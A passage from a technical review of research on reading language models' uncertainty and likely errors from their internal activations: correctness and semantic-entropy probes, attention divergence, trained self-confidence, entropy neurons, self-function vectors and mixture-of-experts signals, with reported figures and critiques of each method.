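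If a probe is trained to predict whether the answer is right, the two questions have different labels, and the probe can separate them if their activations differ. But it can also score well by learning which subjects the model does badly on, such as obscure people or long multiplications. That is useful, but it won't identify a false belief on a subject the model usually gets right.

### Early probes

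In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and others trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. For P(IK), they got better estimates from a probe than from training the model to write the estimate as text. The P(IK) estimates partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were poorly calibrated there.

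Training a probe to predict correctness requires graded answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided grading by training a probe to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary. For each question, they stored the activations behind the model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers to calculate the entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy groups at the threshold that made the values within each group most alike. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.47, 1.57 and 2.05 bits, for example, the threshold would fall between 0.47 and 1.57. The probe learned to predict a question's group from the stored activations. On a new question, it needs only one answer, or none if it uses the activations at the question's last token.

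Tests on five open models with up to 70 billion parameters showed that such probes could estimate semantic entropy before the model had written anything. On question sets they had not been trained on, they also predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness, though not as well as sampling ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to find in the activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. The comparison favours entropy as a training label, but it is not evidence that activations reveal ignorance that entropy misses.

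*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), by Gustaf Ahdritz and others, used a larger model to label a small model's uncertainty about the next token. The uncertainty counts as epistemic if the larger model is confident and aleatoric if the larger model is also uncertain. Suppose the small model splits its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital, and between Sydney and Melbourne when asked for one of the country's two largest cities. Its entropy is 1 bit both times. If the larger model is sure of Canberra but also split between Sydney and Melbourne, the small model's uncertainty is labeled epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the second. Ahdritz and others found that linear probes on the small model's activations could predict when the larger model would be more confident.

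These activations contain information that the output probabilities lack, because they also encode the question. Tomov and colleagues proved that no formula based on the probabilities alone can separate the two cases, but a probe can learn that questions about capitals have one answer. Ahdritz and others also built prompts from Wikidata, a database of facts, to avoid relying on a larger model for labels. Their "forward" prompts have one right answer, such as the country Stockholm is in, while their "backward" prompts have several possible answers.

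The larger model is an imperfect standard. If neither model has learned a fact, the label is "unknowable", and if the larger model is confidently wrong, the label is "knowable". The method also applies to tokens on which the small model is visibly uncertain, so it was not designed to find that model's confident errors.

### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Later work has found many internal signals that predict correctness, but less evidence of one that works across datasets. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) trained a separate correctness probe on each of several datasets. Most probes clearly beat chance on at least one dataset, but accuracy on a given dataset often depended heavily on which dataset the probe was trained on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight vectors of nearly all these probes were almost perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular probes can still give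 similar scores if the activations they use are correlated, but the uneven transfer suggests that these probes did not. The paper concludes that models have several distinct representations of uncertainty, but each probe may instead have learned what makes questions difficult in its own dataset.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, probed attention instead of hidden states. An attention head is a part of the network that gathers information from earlier tokens, and it distributes weights over them that add up to 1. If there are T earlier tokens and the weights form the distribution P, the divergence from an even spread is

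KL(P || uniform) = log T − H(P).

An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over eight tokens scores 0 bits, and one that divides it equally between two of them scores 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Van Dijk averaged each head's score over the answer and trained a probe to predict from these averages whether the answer was correct. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 or 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA.

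The TruthfulQA result is promising, since output entropy tends to miss the common misconceptions this dataset tests. However, there were only 216 examples, and the probe learned from graded answers to other questions in the same dataset. As van Dijk notes, concentrated attention reflects confidence, not necessarily correctness. The signal was spread across the network. On TriviaQA with one Llama model, removing the 50 heads the probe relied on most raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

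### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

The clearest test of what such training produces comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They took ten open models and trained each to predict, before answering, how it would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its consistency depended only on the entropy H of its distribution over the M options:

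consistency = 1 − H / log M.

The table shows four possible distributions over four options, of which the first is right.

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row, confidence would be close to zero if it tracked accuracy, but as high as in the row above if it tracked consistency.

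Yax and colleagues put a linear probe at the end of each network and trained it together with LoRA adapters to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. They kept whole topics out of training. In medicine, for example, they trained on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

Before training, the models' stated percentages were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the average correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73 on the test topics. Some of the difference may come from the switch from written percentages to a probe.

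On the medical test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many questions the model reliably chose a wrong option, so its accuracy was near zero and its confidence was far too high. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, because a lower estimate would require some sign that its favoured option was wrong. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over the ten models, the correlation of confidence with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on science and medicine, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

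These correlations do not show whether training confidence on accuracy made it a better predictor of accuracy than entropy alone. If confidence correlates at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, the correlation between consistency and accuracy can be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.96. Consistency could therefore be a much worse predictor of accuracy than the trained confidence, or a better one.

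The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and on additions and subtractions of the same size. To check whether closeness explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets. The confidence of the models trained on arithmetic followed consistency on science and medical questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

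The order of learning fits the same account. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. It matched accuracy on the individual science and medical questions in the training set only later, and that match did not carry over to the test topics.

Because the activations at the end of a network determine its output probabilities, a probe there might just be recovering those probabilities. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the advantage of accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so information about consistency is available well before the output.

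An internal signal that tracks consistency can be compared to introspection, and one that tracks accuracy to what an outside observer learns by watching someone answer questions on a subject. Training data can contain falsehoods, so a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with nothing in its internal state to distinguish the two.

Tan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on graded answers can help find a model's consistent errors from its activations. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that this ability fades on unfamiliar subjects, where developers without graded answers need it most. For example, a classifier trained on answers about surgery may not detect the error when a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

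The experiment also covered a narrow range of conditions. Most of the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and all were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without written reasoning. Because the adapters changed how each network processed the question, the results show what a model can learn to report, which may differ from what a linear probe could find in the unchanged model.

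### Neurons that adjust entropy

A model can also change how spread out its predictions are without changing which token is most probable. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how a small group of neurons in the last layer does this. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons. They had puzzlingly large weights, although their output seemed to have hardly any effect on the logits (the raw token scores). The mechanism works as follows:

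1. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. At the end, a matrix converts this list into 50,257 logits, one for each token.
2. The matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space. Adding a vector in one of those directions changes the list but adds almost nothing to any logit.
3. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in the ignored directions, so they make the list longer as a vector without favouring any token.
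4. Just before the matrix, a step called layer normalisation rescales the list to a standard size. If an entropy neuron has made the vector longer, this step shrinks everything else in it.
5. All the logits then shrink by nearly the same factor. This has the same effect as a higher temperature, so entropy rises and the order of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and two candidate tokens have logits that differ by 2. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5. Normalisation then shrinks the part that does affect the logits to 3/5 of its former size, so the logits differ by 1.2. The probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23, and the entropy rises to 0.78 bits.

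Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activity and measuring how much the model's loss changed, both with normalisation working as usual and with its scale held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

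"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" also reports neurons that push the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Models tend to fall back on these frequencies when they are very uncertain. Neurons that lower confidence increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. When a text repeated an earlier passage, entropy neurons raised the entropy of the predicted continuation, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

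Entropy partly reflects a learned adjustment that applies to all tokens at once. The adjustment can improve calibration, since training rewards a model for spreading its probability where confident predictions tend to fail. But if the model ranks Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia, the adjustment cannot reverse that order. A rise in entropy from this source also does not show that the model has found evidence for another answer.

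*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models internally represent the entropy of their own predictions. When the researchers grouped activations by entropy, the group averages lay in order along a curve. An instruction-tuned model represented entropy along one set of directions when reading its own earlier replies and a nearly perpendicular set when reading another model's. An entropy probe could therefore fail when the source of the text changes, even if the model and chat format stay the same. An internal representation of surprise also affected output entropy.

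### Self-function vectors

Other researchers have tried to split entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts from inside a single model. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (ACL 2026), Chung, Song and colleagues tried this for prompts that teach a task through worked examples.

They start from the split used for ensembles, with possible readings of the task in place of separate models. The average entropy once the task is fixed counts as aleatoric, and the mutual information between the answer and the task as epistemic. The method has four steps:

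1. Find the attention heads that represent the task. The researchers scramble the labels in the examples, then set one head at a time to its average activity on correctly labelled prompts. They keep the 20 heads that do most to restore the right answer's probability.
2. Run the actual prompt and add up the activity of those heads at its last token. The sum is the self-function vector.
3. Run the prompt again and add this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network.
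4. Take the entropy of the new prediction as the aleatoric part, and subtract it from the original entropy to get the epistemic part.

The formula averages over many possible tasks, but Chung and colleagues use a single vector. Averaging up to 50 random versions changed the estimate by only 2% to 3%, but all the versions came from the same prompt and heads, so they may not represent different readings of the task. The method also allows the new entropy to exceed the original. The epistemic part would then be negative, which is impossible for mutual information.

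The test of the method used multiple-choice questions based on WordNet, a dictionary database, with prompts changed in controlled ways. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of values, measured how well the aleatoric estimate followed each change. The estimate should rise when the examples become ambiguous or unreliable. It should stay the same when the question is reworded and filled with stray symbols, because the answer does not change.

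| Change to the prompt | Desired correlation | Llama 2 7B, plain entropy | Llama 2 7B, self-function vector | Llama 2 70B, plain entropy | Llama 2 70B, self-function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples with two right answers | High | 0.514 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| More wrong labels in the examples | High | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.734 | 0.798 |
| Question reworded, with stray symbols | Near zero | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.026 |

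The self-function vector did better than plain entropy in five of the six comparisons, but mostly by small margins. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reported that the researchers said performance was consistent from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the table, the larger model's correlation is less than half the smaller model's for examples with two right answers and nearly five times as high for wrong labels.

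These tests assess the aleatoric estimate but provide little evidence that the remainder measures ignorance. With the 70-billion-parameter model, even plain entropy barely tracked the rewording, so the rewording may not have created much epistemic uncertainty to detect. The paper also gives contradictory results for the synthetic experiment that justified this test. The main text reports that epistemic uncertainty rose while the aleatoric part stayed nearly fixed, but an appendix reports the reverse.

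The method was clearly better than plain entropy at flagging wrong answers on grade-school maths with Llama 2 7B, with an AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.554. On the other four datasets the gain was less than 0.03, even though Chung and colleagues had tuned the choice of layer and number of heads for this task.

### Disagreement among experts

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains dozens of small networks called experts. For every token, a router gives each expert a probability and selects a few, and the layer sums their weighted outputs. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) liken differences between the selected experts to disagreement in an ensemble, and so treat them as a possible sign of epistemic uncertainty. They also measure the entropy of the router's probabilities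 and how widely the model uses its experts over an answer.

Differences between experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only loosely comparable to differences between members of an ensemble. Each ensemble member predicts the whole answer, so when members differ, they disagree about the answer. Experts contribute different parts of one calculation, so their outputs may differ simply because they have specialised.

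Fonseca and colleagues tested OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts for each token, and Gemma 4 26B, which selects 8 of 128. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared answers with reference evidence and marked the false passages. A classifier called InnerExpert then learned to predict those marks from all the expert signals together with scores based on hidden states and attention. The training questions concerned news from 2024 and 2025. The tests used news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for whole answers:

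| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of the router | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Entropy of the output tokens | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Neither the experts' similarity nor the router's entropy worked on both models, so neither is a general measure of ignorance. The combined classifier was much better and also located false tokens within an answer with an AUROC of about 0.75. It needs only one answer, but extracting all the signals makes generation take about three times as long.

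Part of InnerExpert's success may have little to do with uncertainty. On OLMoE, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.172, which means wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than right ones. Something other than uncertainty, perhaps length, seems to have distinguished the two groups. InnerExpert scores an answer by its most suspicious token, and this maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a comparison with answer length would be informative.

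The mistakes models make on the news questions are also mostly inventions, because a model asked about events after its training has usually had no chance to learn an answer. Fonseca and colleagues chose these questions partly for that reason. They acknowledge that when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, detectors based on internal signals classify the answer as certain.
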